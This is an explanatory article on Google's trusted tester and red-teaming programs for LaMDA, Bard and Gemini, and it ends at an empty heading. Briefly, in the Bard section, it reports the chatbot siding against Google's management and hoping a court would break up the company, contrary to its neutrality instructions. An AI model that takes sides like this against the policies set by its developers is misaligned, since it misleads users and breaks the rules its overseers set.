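# Google's trusted tester programs for unreleased AI models, from AI Test Kitchen to Gemini Ultra and Project Astra

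## What a trusted tester is and where testing sits in a Google release

A trusted tester is a person or organisation outside Google that the company selects to use a product or model before general release. Google has used the phrase for more than a decade, for cloud software, phone features and artificial intelligence. Since 2022 it has given selected outsiders early access to chatbots, to its Gemini AI models, and to assistants and robots that may never go on sale. In return, Google gets feedback and sometimes a customer who is ready to use the product on launch day.

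### One name for very different groups

"Trusted tester" was once a formal release phase in Google's cloud business. Google Cloud (2014) said the name was confusing and peculiar to Google, and replaced the phase with the industry's usual "alpha" and "beta". Google Cloud also had a Trusted Tester program, which involved a small group of customers in designing a product while engineers were still working it out. Kershaw (2014), the product director who announced the change, renamed it the Early Access Program.

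Google kept using the phrase elsewhere in the company. People with disabilities can apply to its Accessibility Trusted Tester program. Members try new products before the public does and report directly to the engineers, according to Google's *Initiatives and Research*. Google's *Accessibility testing*, a guide for product teams, lists survey answers, interviews, and video recordings of themselves using the product among the things these testers can supply. PiunikaWeb reported that Google first ran the program in the United States and Canada and later extended it to Britain. In *Four new ways we're partnering with the disability community*, Google also gives the trusted tester title to athletes from the US blind athletes' association, who comment on the accessibility features of Pixel phones.

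AI widened the range of testers again. Google took sign-ups from consumers for AI Test Kitchen, its 2022 app for trying out a chatbot, and later enlisted research institutions and robot makers as trusted testers of more specialised systems. In 2026 it added organisations that defend computer networks. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* introduced the Fairwind Program for a "trusted group" of cloud customers, government agencies and security firms. Google calls them partners rather than testers and vets them far more heavily. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and ethical record. The range now runs from a blind athlete trying a phone camera to a telecom company's security team looking for software flaws, and almost all they have in common as testers is that Google chose them.

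### From employees to everyone

Google's product lines have different names for the stages of a release. Employees usually get access first, followed by outside specialists, selected early users, anyone willing to use unfinished software, and finally all customers.

Testing starts with employees, who use their own company's unreleased product, often in their daily work, a practice the software industry calls dogfooding. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, classes such releases as "internal deployments" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. Employees are quick to find crashes, wrong answers and clumsy design, but they don't represent the public well, since many of them know how the product works and few have a reason to abuse it. Their findings stay inside the company unless Google publishes them.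 Internal use can also be risky, and the framework has a separate "high-risk" category for cases such as employees using a model to build security infrastructure or to automate AI research.

External safety testers, by contrast, are outside specialists whom Google asks to look for dangerous capabilities or failures. Much of their work is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or faulty output so that the developer can fix the faults. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that Google picks independent groups for their knowledge of a field and their experience in evaluating models, and that the groups choose their own methods. Specialists in chemical and biological risks worked through attack scenarios and found that Gemini 3 Pro could save a trained person some time but gave an untrained one little help. The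 outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024 had several weeks with the model and could turn its safety filters down or off.

The public sees this work only in Google's summary. Google's account of the chemical and biological tests mentions "third party evaluator(s)" without naming them, so readers cannot ask them whether the summary is fair. The groups tested a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro rather than the one Google released, though Google concluded from its own evaluations that the difference was immaterial. More recently, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations, in which the test questions stay inside an encrypted environment so that nobody can tune later models to them.

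Trusted testers in the everyday sense come next. For business products, the equivalent is a private preview, which gives only invited or approved customers access to an unfinished product. Google Cloud calls its most restricted stage "early access". It says that this stage is limited to an invited group whose members may have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and that features may change without warning or never ship. Some of what testers try is a research prototype, Google's label for a system it shows or tests to learn from its use, without promising a product. Project Astra, an assistant that can watch through a phone's camera, began under that label. Google learns things from these testers that it cannot learn from its staff, such as how a model handles a law firm's real files or a stranger's kitchen. Each tester sees only their own sessions, and one who has signed a confidentiality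 agreement may not be free to describe even those.

A public preview is open to anyone who accepts its terms. Google Cloud says its previews last about six months on average, are intended only for test environments, and come with no promise of technical support or a guaranteed level of service. Google benefits from the larger number of users, because a fault that appears once in a million conversations will not turn up among a few hundred testers. The public preview is also the first stage at which journalists and academics can examine the model and publish their results without asking Google's permission.

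At general availability, Google offers the product to all eligible customers with normal support. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, incidents after release can still lead Google to revise its assessment of a model's risks.

### Products that take another route

Few products follow this order exactly, and the labels change. *And then there were two* (2020) announced that Google Cloud was cutting its launch stages from four to two, "preview" and "general availability", but Google Cloud documentation from 2025 again has a separate value for "private preview". Google uses "experimental" for an early stage of its Maps products. A product can also stay in preview for a long time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still officially a preview when Google announced its next generation of models in the autumn of 2026, as the developer blog post *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* noted.

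Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before publishing its model card, the safety document in which a developer usually describes a model, its evaluations and its known limits. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April 2025 that the model had no card because the company considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American government's safety institute had tested the model, and got no answer to that question. Google published the card on 16 April, along with a "preview" that PauseAI considers essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers".

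Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave Fortune two possible explanations. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, or it might have finished them but held back the results until all its users had the model. These are very different kinds of conduct, but outsiders could not tell which had occurred. A Google spokesperson said only that the company would publish a fuller safety report once per model family.

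### Why "testing" is hard to judge from outside

Google lets outsiders in early to find harms, to improve the product, and to prepare customers for launch. Each purpose calls for different people. Finding harms takes people who will try to make the model produce harmful output and can recognise a dangerous answer. Typical users are better for improving the product; a blind person's view of a screen reader, for example, is worth more than an engineer's guess. Preparing customers requires the customers themselves, who need time to fit the product into their systems and work out what it will cost. Google Cloud was open about this last motive in its 2020 announcement, promising that final prices would usually be known by the preview stage.

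One program can serve all three, as the release of Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026 shows. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) presented it on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon", but the public could not use it that day. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to safety, while IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) attributed it to further testing of both safety and performance. Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google would open the model to subscribers of its most expensive consumer plan once the company was satisfied that the model was robust enough.

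Meanwhile, the Fairwind partners already had the model. That program is meant to let hospitals, governments and telecom companies find and patch holes in their software before attackers get a comparable tool. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that these users received the model without its usual guardrails. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

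People can sincerely use the word "testing" for activities that serve different purposes. Suppose a hospital's security team spent those thirteen days with the model, patching the hospital's software and reporting wrong answers. The patching is preparation, and the reports improve the product. If the model did something reckless, Google also learned about a harm. The team may also have become a better customer, since organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team.

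An outsider can then learn very little from the word. Thirteen days of testing, or any number of testers, could mean a determined effort to break the model or a round of product feedback. A lack of reported problems is also weak evidence of safety, because people busy patching software don't check whether the model will help with nerve agents. An outsider would need to know whether a bad result could have moved the launch date. A search for harms is a check on a release only if its findings can delay or stop it, whereas preparing customers assumes that the release will happen. Companies seldom publish this information, and it can't be worked out from the dates alone.

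Limited access can also be a safeguard without any testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses the Fairwind Program under "Trusted Access" in the chapter on safety and security measures, and independent external safety testing in a separate chapter on severe risks.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists its four areas as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. New versions followed in February and September 2025, and the current one, version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. The framework's central idea is the critical capability level, a threshold at which a model could pose severe risk without added safeguards. A model reaches one such level if it can help with major cyberattacks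 enough to cause severe additional expected harm. Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. Google DeepMind commits to assessing a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. If the model has reached a critical level, the release needs internal approval based on a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

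In a footnote, Google says it may skip the assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one "to a small number of trusted testers". An internal governance body must first find the remaining risk acceptable, even assuming the model has reached one of the levels. The reasoning is partly sensible, since a few dozen known users can do less damage than millions of anonymous ones, and Google can cut them off. But trusted testers may get a model before it is tested for dangerous capabilities, so their early access does not show that it has passed those tests. A small release can also be risky. The Argon defenders were a select group too, and they had the version without guardrails, which is presumably why Google vets them so closely.

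The commitments on outside specialists are looser. Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate" and consulting outside experts "as needed", but it sets no minimum period of access and does not promise to publish their findings. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to inform government authorities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment of the April text, welcomes the new tracked levels and the stronger security standard but calls the governance section thin. It concludes that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

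## AI Test Kitchen and the restricted release of LaMDA in 2022

In August 2022, Google began to let members of the public try LaMDA, its chatbot model, through a phone app called AI Test Kitchen. The app offered three small demos, one of them limited to conversation about dogs. By then, some Google researchers had spent about two years asking the company to release a chatbot.

### Meena, the chatbot Google kept to itself

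LaMDA grew out of Meena, a chatbot that Google described in January 2020 without letting the public try it. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training, and Google trained it on public social-media conversations. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) reported a test in which crowdworkers held about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" did not count as a specific reply to "I love tennis". Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, and people averaged 86%.

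Crowdworkers could mark a factually wrong reply as not making sense, but neither measure covered harm. Adiwardana and Luong cited safety and bias as their reasons for not releasing a demo, but said Google might share the trained model in the coming months to help other researchers.

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers behind Meena, pushed Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Fox Business. They also tried to get the chatbot into Google Assistant, the company's voice helper, and later asked for a public demo. OpenAI had set a precedent for a partial release by giving researchers a version of its GPT-2 model while withholding the program from the public.

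Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the Meena chatbot until 2020, said Google's leaders refused even a limited release and told the team that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years". Some employees also had in mind the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler.

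### What LaMDA could and could not do

The team gave Meena more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, introduced it at the company's annual conference in May 2021 with two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Google (2021) said it was still working to make sure the model met its standards for fairness, accuracy, safety and privacy.

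*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) set out the technical details the following January. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. Making the model larger alone improved its conversation but did little for safety. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected this, since a model that learns to predict the next word will imitate the unsafe parts of its training text along with the rest. To address this, they fine-tuned the model for three qualities, which meant training it further on a much smaller set of examples that people had judged or corrected.

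For conversational quality, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and other crowdworkers marked whether each reply was sensible, specific or interesting. The last two labels matter because a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% for sensibleness.

For safety, the researchers wrote a list of things LaMDA should never do, such as give medical advice, promote violence or repeat racial slurs. Participants then held 8,000 conversations with the model, some ordinary, some on sensitive subjects, and some in which they tried to provoke a bad reply. Three raters checked each reply against the list, and a reply counted as safe only if at least two of them cleared it on every point.

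LaMDA learned from these ratings to predict how a person would judge a reply, so the same model could write replies and score them. It generates several candidates and discards those whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It then ranks the rest by this sum, in which each P is the estimated probability that raters would apply the label:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The third quality was groundedness, the share of replies with claims about the world that an authoritative source supports. The researchers gave LaMDA a calculator, a translator and a search system, and trained it to check its drafts. When one researcher asked about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the basic model's draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is unlikely, as he had been active since 1918 and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched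 for the two names twice, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

Fine-tuning produced large gains. Known sources supported 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the world, and raters found 92.3% of its replies sensible. When LaMDA played the role of Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, users found 65% of its messages helpful, compared with 18% for the version without fine-tuning.

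LaMDA's failures were also easy to find. About 30% of the Everest replies contained facts that the raters could not trace to a known source. In another conversation, LaMDA correctly denied that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, but a few lines later it said he had brought back moon rock. Fine-tuning improved LaMDA's safety considerably, but it still did much worse than crowdworkers who replied to the same prompts. Thoppilan and colleagues thought these crowdworkers might be a weak standard, because they had little training and no incentive to write well.

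The paper also acknowledges the limits of the testing. Everyone who conversed with LaMDA for the safety data lived in the United States, and people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers. Most people who tried to provoke LaMDA found the common problems but missed the rare ones, some of which could be severe. Thoppilan and colleagues wanted such testing to run continuously, at scale and with more diverse people, which is a fair argument for letting outsiders test the model.

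### From announcement to first users

Google announced AI Test Kitchen on 11 May 2022 at I/O, its annual developer conference, along with an improved model, LaMDA 2. Pichai (2022) said that thousands of employees had already tried LaMDA and that their use had significantly improved its quality and reduced inaccurate or offensive responses, but he gave no figures for these improvements. The app would extend this testing to a broader audience. Ghahramani (2022), in *Understanding the world through language*, wrote that Google would open it to "small groups of people gradually". Pichai said that Google would widen access over the coming months, consult AI researchers, social scientists and human rights experts, and share its findings.

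On 25 August 2022, Google put up a web page where the public could request access to AI Test Kitchen, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Small groups of Android users in the United States were first, and iPhone users were to follow within weeks, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. In October, Google opened registration in New Zealand.

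It is unclear how many people Google admitted, because neither Ghahramani's announcement nor the New Zealand one gives a number, and "small groups" could mean dozens of people or thousands. The testers were unusual because they had volunteered. Google invited people to register their interest and did not ask for any expertise.

### Three ways to limit a conversation

Someone using a general chatbot can type anything and hope for an answer. Each AI Test Kitchen demo took away part of that freedom.

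In "Imagine It", the user named a place or picked an opening prompt, and LaMDA described the scene. The user could then choose from a few follow-up questions generated by the app, 9to5Google reported. Because LaMDA was largely answering these generated questions after the first step, the user had few chances to steer it towards something nasty.

In "List It", the user entered a goal and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks, which restricted the form of the answer but left the subject fairly open. Engadget's *Google’s AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model* gives the examples of learning the ukulele and growing a garden, for which the app might list vegetables, steps to take and weather conditions to consider. Users could presumably enter dangerous goals too, so this demo must have relied more on Google's filters.

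"Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" allowed free conversation on a single subject. Pichai said that if a user brought up cricket, LaMDA would lead the conversation back to dogs, because Google had "primed" it for the topic. Thoppilan and colleagues had similarly started each conversation in a test with one line in which LaMDA introduced itself as Mount Everest, and 91% of its messages then suited the role. For the app, Google developed further techniques to keep LaMDA on topic.

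These limits reduced both the risk of harm and how much Google could learn. A tester who could talk only about dogs would not discover how LaMDA answered someone who had taken too many sleeping pills. Meta planned fewer such limits for its rival model, BlenderBot 3. ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* compared the two and noted that Meta had designed its model for open-ended conversation, with access to the internet and a long-term memory.

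The app took the same approach with images. On 2 November 2022 Google previewed a "Season 2" with two text-to-image demos, according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories* (2022). Users designed a city in City Dreamer and a monster in Wobble. Both demos used Imagen, which Google had until then kept from the public, Gizmodo reported. Limiting the demos to cities and cartoonish monsters made it hard to produce a fake photograph of a politician, but it also meant Google could learn little about how people would try to make one.

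### One exchange, from prompt to label

An exchange from Imagine It in Pichai's keynote shows how the safeguards worked together. The steps below are based on the LaMDA paper and Google's description of the app, and Google may have changed some details for LaMDA 2.

The user starts with the words "Imagine I'm at the deepest part of the ocean". LaMDA writes several candidate replies and estimates how safe each one is. A reply that dwelt on drowning in gory detail would probably fall below the threshold, and the model would discard it. The ranking formula then decides between the survivors. Suppose that one is a plain description of dark water, with a 0.9 chance of seeming sensible, 0.5 of seeming specific and 0.3 of seeming interesting. Its score is 3.5. Another is more vivid but slightly odd, with chances of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, and it scores 3.9. The odd one wins, even though sensibleness counts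 three times as much as either of the other qualities. (The numbers are invented.)

The app also filtered out words and phrases that broke Google's policies. Google's New Zealand announcement (Google, 2022) lists sexually explicit, hateful, violent, dangerous and illegal content, as well as personal information. It does not specify whether the filter checked what users typed, what LaMDA wrote or both.

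BigDATAwire quotes the reply that Pichai showed, which places the user in the Mariana Trench, in total darkness, with waves crashing against the walls of a submarine. Suggested questions appeared below the reply, such as which creatures live there.

The user could then rate the reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Waves do not crash at the bottom of the Mariana Trench, almost eleven kilometres below the surface, so a careful user would have chosen "untrue". But the scene is atmospheric, and many people would surely have chosen "nice". Neither the safety score nor the word filter could have caught the mistake, because it wasn't unsafe. Even an "untrue" label would not have told Google which sentence was wrong. Thoppilan and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in their safety ratings, which recorded that a reply was unsafe but not how unsafe.

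Google said it would use the ratings, without linking them to users' Google accounts, to improve its future products.

### Who was allowed to break it

Before giving the public access to LaMDA, Google tested it internally for about a year, then enlisted product experts for adversarial testing. They found further harmful outputs, some of them subtle. The model had trouble telling harmless prompts from hostile ones that used the same terms, and sometimes gave no reply when those terms came up. It could also produce toxic replies, or stereotypes about people's gender or cultural background. Google acknowledged that its safeguards had reduced these risks but not eliminated them.

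Google did not allow users of the app to continue this work. Its policies prohibited them from "knowingly generating" hateful, violent or sexually explicit content, which is largely what red-teamers are asked to do. The people who had helped to train LaMDA had more freedom. Thoppilan and colleagues gave them a version with no active safety filters, warned them that it might say inappropriate things, and told some of them to be as provocative as possible.

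Google could therefore learn a good deal from the app about whether people liked LaMDA and which everyday replies they found rude or wrong. But the app was poorly suited to finding the rare, severe failures that Thoppilan and colleagues worried about. A user might find one by accident, but was unlikely to in a conversation about dogs.

It is unclear what the feedback changed. In its New Zealand announcement, about two months into the American trial, Google credited LaMDA's improvements to internal testing and mentioned none that came from the app's users. This omission may mean little, since the announcement largely repeated text Google had published in August. Google also described outside feedback in the announcement as "the next, most helpful step" for improving the model.

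### Blake Lemoine and the release that may have been

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations he had with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient. Google fired him in 2022, saying that his concerns had no merit and that his disclosures broke its employment and data-security rules. Most experts also rejected the claim.

Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, but decided against it after his views started to cause controversy inside the company. The Journal attributes this account only to Lemoine, who had an obvious interest in appearing to have influenced the decision. The account is at least compatible with Google's announcement of LaMDA 2 at the conference, which gave nobody outside the company immediate access. If he is right, his claims may have delayed or narrowed the release, but they did not stop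 it, because the app opened in August.

Thoppilan and colleagues at Google had warned in January that people tend to attribute a personality to chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine, and Lemoine's case also illustrated this risk. Long, personal conversations like those he published would have been difficult in a demo that kept bringing the conversation back to dogs. Google, however, presented the dog demo as a test of staying on topic and gave no sign that it had Lemoine in mind.

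### Caution, reputation and delay

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, and it became hugely popular within days. At a staff meeting that December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which relied on a CNBC report. They worried that a chatbot would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. They also contrasted Google with small startups that had less to lose, according to Gizmodo, which drew on the same CNBC report. Dean said that Google wanted to put language models into more prominent products, but that it was "super important we get this right".

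James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, argued more broadly for caution at a conference that month. He said these technologies carry "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (quoted in Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

Google's public announcements had talked about inaccurate and offensive replies. Concern for reputation is a separate reason to delay a release, though it often leads to the same decision. People who had used LaMDA-based tools told the Journal they had seen them invent restaurants. Such an error does the user little harm, but the embarrassment could be expensive for a company whose main business depends on people trusting its search results. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared for search advertising, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet,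 took in during 2022.

A company protecting its reputation can also miss harms that nobody notices. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely refers to women as chief executives. No single conversation would cause a scandal, so the pattern might never reach a newspaper, but it could still affect millions of users. A company that mainly feared bad headlines would do less to prevent this bias than to stop the model from inventing restaurants.

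The quality of the technology was also in doubt. The novelist Robin Sloan, who had tried one of Google's unreleased AI experiments, told Fortune (2023) that it was impressive enough to raise his expectations, but then disappointed him in "a thousand little ways" that showed it had no idea what was going on. He found it of little use for his own writing.

De Freitas and Shazeer thought Google was too slow. Pichai personally asked them to stay, without promising to release LaMDA, but they left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Its chatbots, which imitate figures such as Socrates, were open to users by 2022. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Digital Trends' *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims* summarized the Journal's findings as a major opportunity lost because Google's leaders were too cautious.

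ChatGPT's popularity supports that view as a commercial judgement. It is weaker evidence about safety, because people took up ChatGPT in large numbers even though it often gave wrong answers confidently. Google's caution gained some support in February 2023, when Microsoft had to put new limits on its Bing chatbot after users reported inaccurate and sometimes unhinged replies.

Keeping LaMDA from the general public in 2022 therefore seems reasonable. Google's refusal to give outside researchers access to Meena in 2020 is harder to understand. They would have been few and known to the company, and they might have found some of the rare failures that crowdworkers missed. Google could reply that the delay gave it time to develop the safety training that Meena lacked and LaMDA later received, but safety researchers would have wanted to examine Meena because of its known faults.

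ChatGPT changed Google's decisions about releasing chatbots faster than it changed the technology. In early 2023, Google told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products. Because of the excitement about chatbots, it now wanted to give testers Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, even if Bard wasn't perfect.

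## Bard's six weeks of outside testing in 2023

Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to trusted testers the same day. On 21 March it began admitting the public in the United States and Britain from a waitlist. Much of what is publicly known about the 43 days in between comes from leaked memos, leaked screenshots and a recording of a staff meeting.

Google gave the Bard team 100 days to produce a competitor to ChatGPT, Quartz reported, citing Wired. Sissie Hsiao, a vice president who worked on the chatbot, described the demand as "quality over speed, but fast". If the 100 days began in December 2022, they ended in March or early April, so Google may have had a launch month in mind before any outsider had tried Bard. However, the deadline may have been for building the chatbot rather than releasing it.

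### An error on the first day

In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) wrote that Google would make Bard more widely available "in the coming weeks". Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power than the full model, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. The only reason Pichai gave for starting with testers was that Google would combine their feedback with its own testing to make sure Bard's answers met a high standard of quality, safety and "groundedness in real-world information".

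His post included an animation of Bard at work. In it, a user asks which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old, and Bard answers that the telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004. Bove (2023) pointed out in *A robot's $100 billion error* that the James Webb telescope did not launch until 2021. The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay spotted the mistake, according to Quartz, and Reuters and New Scientist reported it.

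Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% on Wednesday 8 February, which wiped out about $100 billion of the company's market value. Michigan Public (2023) reported that they were down by as much as 9% at one point that day. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot*, wrote only that the blunder "contributed" to the fall. This caution seems right, because Microsoft had given investors another reason to worry about Google's search business that same week by unveiling a new version of Bing that used ChatGPT's technology.

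A Google spokesperson told reporters that the error highlighted "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. WRAL TechWire carried the same statement. The tester program did begin that week, but Google published the faulty answer the same day it let the testers in, so none of them could have caught it before it was published. Michigan Public reported that the advertisement aired only hours before a Google event in Paris on 8 February, which would have given the testers two days, but Pichai's post of 6 February already contained the animation.

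A tester program was an odd remedy for this mistake. Outside testers are useful for finding faults that nobody at the company thought to look for, but checking a handful of claims in an advertisement is ordinary editing. Somebody at Google presumably chose that answer to show the product at its best, and anyone could have found the problem with a web search, as people on social media pointed out.

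Bard still made such errors after six weeks of testing. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), which announced the opening of the waitlist, included a list of houseplants in which Bard gave the wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant. This time Hsiao and Collins pointed out the error themselves and gave the right name.

Employees were still asking about the telescope at a staff meeting on 2 March, where one called the demo "demoralizing" and asked what had really happened. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, answered that "Bard has not launched" and that Google had told the world it was only experimenting. Krawczyk also insisted that Bard was "not search" but a creative companion, though he conceded that Google could not stop people from using it like search. If people were going to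 ask Bard for facts, Google had to test its factual accuracy even if it did not call the product search.

### What 80,000 employees did

Google had meant to involve its whole staff from the start. *Google CEO wants all staff to test Bard, the ChatGPT competitor* (Chandler, 2023) reported that Pichai sent an email on 6 February calling on all employees to try Bard and likening the effort to an internal hackathon. TechRadar's *Google CEO enlists entire company to chat up Bard AI* presented a later memo as a reaction to the news of Bard's shortcomings. Pichai's email came two days before that news, though the embarrassment may have added urgency.

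Google employees began testing Bard company-wide on 14 February. The next day Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours that week testing it, according to Business Insider. He wanted them to "pressure test" Bard, according to a memo quoted by VKTR, and said that thousands of people inside and outside the company were already rating its answers. By 21 March, 80,000 employees had taken part. If each had only one conversation with Bard, that would still be ten times as many conversations as LaMDA's researchers had collected for its safety training.

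Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search, sent employees a page of instructions to talk to Bard about subjects they knew well and rewrite any wrong answers. 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers*, based on a CNBC report, quotes the reasoning: "Bard learns best by example".

Unlike AI Test Kitchen's labels, a rewritten reply showed which part of the original was wrong. An employee who saw the list of houseplants could have corrected only the wrong name, and the model could then have trained on the corrected list. But correcting one plant's name does little to stop the model from producing other made-up names.

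Under the instructions, employees also had to write in the first person, politely and casually, and keep a neutral tone without opinions. They were not to make assumptions about people based on race, religion, age or similar categories, or to suggest that Bard had emotions or human experiences.

Google told employees to give a thumbs-down to legal, medical or financial advice and to hateful or abusive answers, and not to rewrite them. Maxwell and Langley (2023), in *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs*, explained that a wrong answer on such subjects carries a high risk, so Google wanted Bard to avoid them. The rule makes sense because an engineer's well-meaning rewrite could teach a chatbot to give medical advice more confidently. But a thumbs-down, like LaMDA's safety ratings, did not record how bad an answer was, so Google got the least detailed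 feedback on the most dangerous answers.

Raghavan told employees that their work would speed up the model's training and "test its load capacity", meaning whether the system could handle so many users at once. Both were sensible ways to prepare for a launch, but neither involved looking for reasons to delay it. As a reward, Google offered employees a badge for their internal profiles, and the ten most active contributors in Raghavan's division would get to give him their feedback in person.

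Many employees were unenthusiastic about testing Bard. Google had begun laying off about 12,000 people weeks earlier, and some of the remaining staff used the test to ask Bard about the layoffs. One asked whether it was appropriate for a chief executive who had just made those cuts to send a cheerful email asking staff to play with a chatbot. Bard replied that it was "inappropriate for him to ask employees to play with their chatbot at this time".

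The joke was also a decent test, because the instructions called for a neutral tone and Bard sided against Google's management. The fault employees had found was still there almost a month later, on launch day. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher in Hong Kong, asked Bard about the US government's antitrust case against Google, and it replied that it hoped the court would break the company up. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) quotes a Google spokesperson as responding that Bard "should not respond in a way that endorses a particular viewpoint on subjective topics".

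A much smaller group of employees did the red-teaming. According to Google's *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI*, hundreds of staff from a wide range of backgrounds volunteered to deliberately break Google's rules for Bard before its release. The red-teaming also led to the clearest example of a change. Google tested Bard for replies that could make it seem like a person, found some that worried it, and restricted Bard's use of "I" statements. In February, employees had been rewriting answers in the first person, so Google seems to have become stricter about this over time, though it did not date the change. Doshi (2023) gave the US Senate the same example that November in *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google*.

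### Who the outsiders were

Outside testers are much harder to trace. On 21 March, Pichai wrote to employees that Google had invited 10,000 trusted testers "from a variety of backgrounds and perspectives". Business Today's *'Things can go wrong'* (2023) printed the memo in full. Pichai did not mention how many people accepted or how often a typical tester used Bard.

Liedtke described the testers as a small group "hand-picked by Google". Pichai did not say in his announcement or his memo how the company picked them, what terms they accepted, or whether the 10,000 included specialists in subjects such as medicine, who could have recognised a dangerous answer that sounded right.

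One recorded route to early access was an email Google sent to some of its Pixel Superfans, a club for enthusiasts of its phones, shortly before the waitlist opened. Android Central's *Pixel Superfans receive an invitation to test Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT* described the recipients as a small, random group. The email offered them access as soon as Bard launched, according to 9to5Google's *Google is giving some Pixel Superfans early access to Bard*, which soon added an update that the public waitlist was open. The invitation therefore gave them priority at launch, and they probably did little or no testing during the six weeks.

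Testers chosen at random from a club for fans of Google's phones are still fans, and they are likely to be patient with Google's mistakes and generous with their ratings. Pichai's mention of varied backgrounds suggests that Google did not find all 10,000 testers this way, but he offered no breakdown.

It is also unclear what the outside testers found. Hsiao and Collins wrote on 21 March that Google had "learned a lot so far by testing Bard", but they gave no example of anything an outside tester had discovered. Google did describe the restriction on "I" statements, but in its account of internal tests. The outside testers may well have improved Bard through thousands of small ratings, each too minor to write about. But the public evidence for the value of the testing comes almost entirely from employees, including some who thought Google was ignoring them.

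### "Please do not launch"

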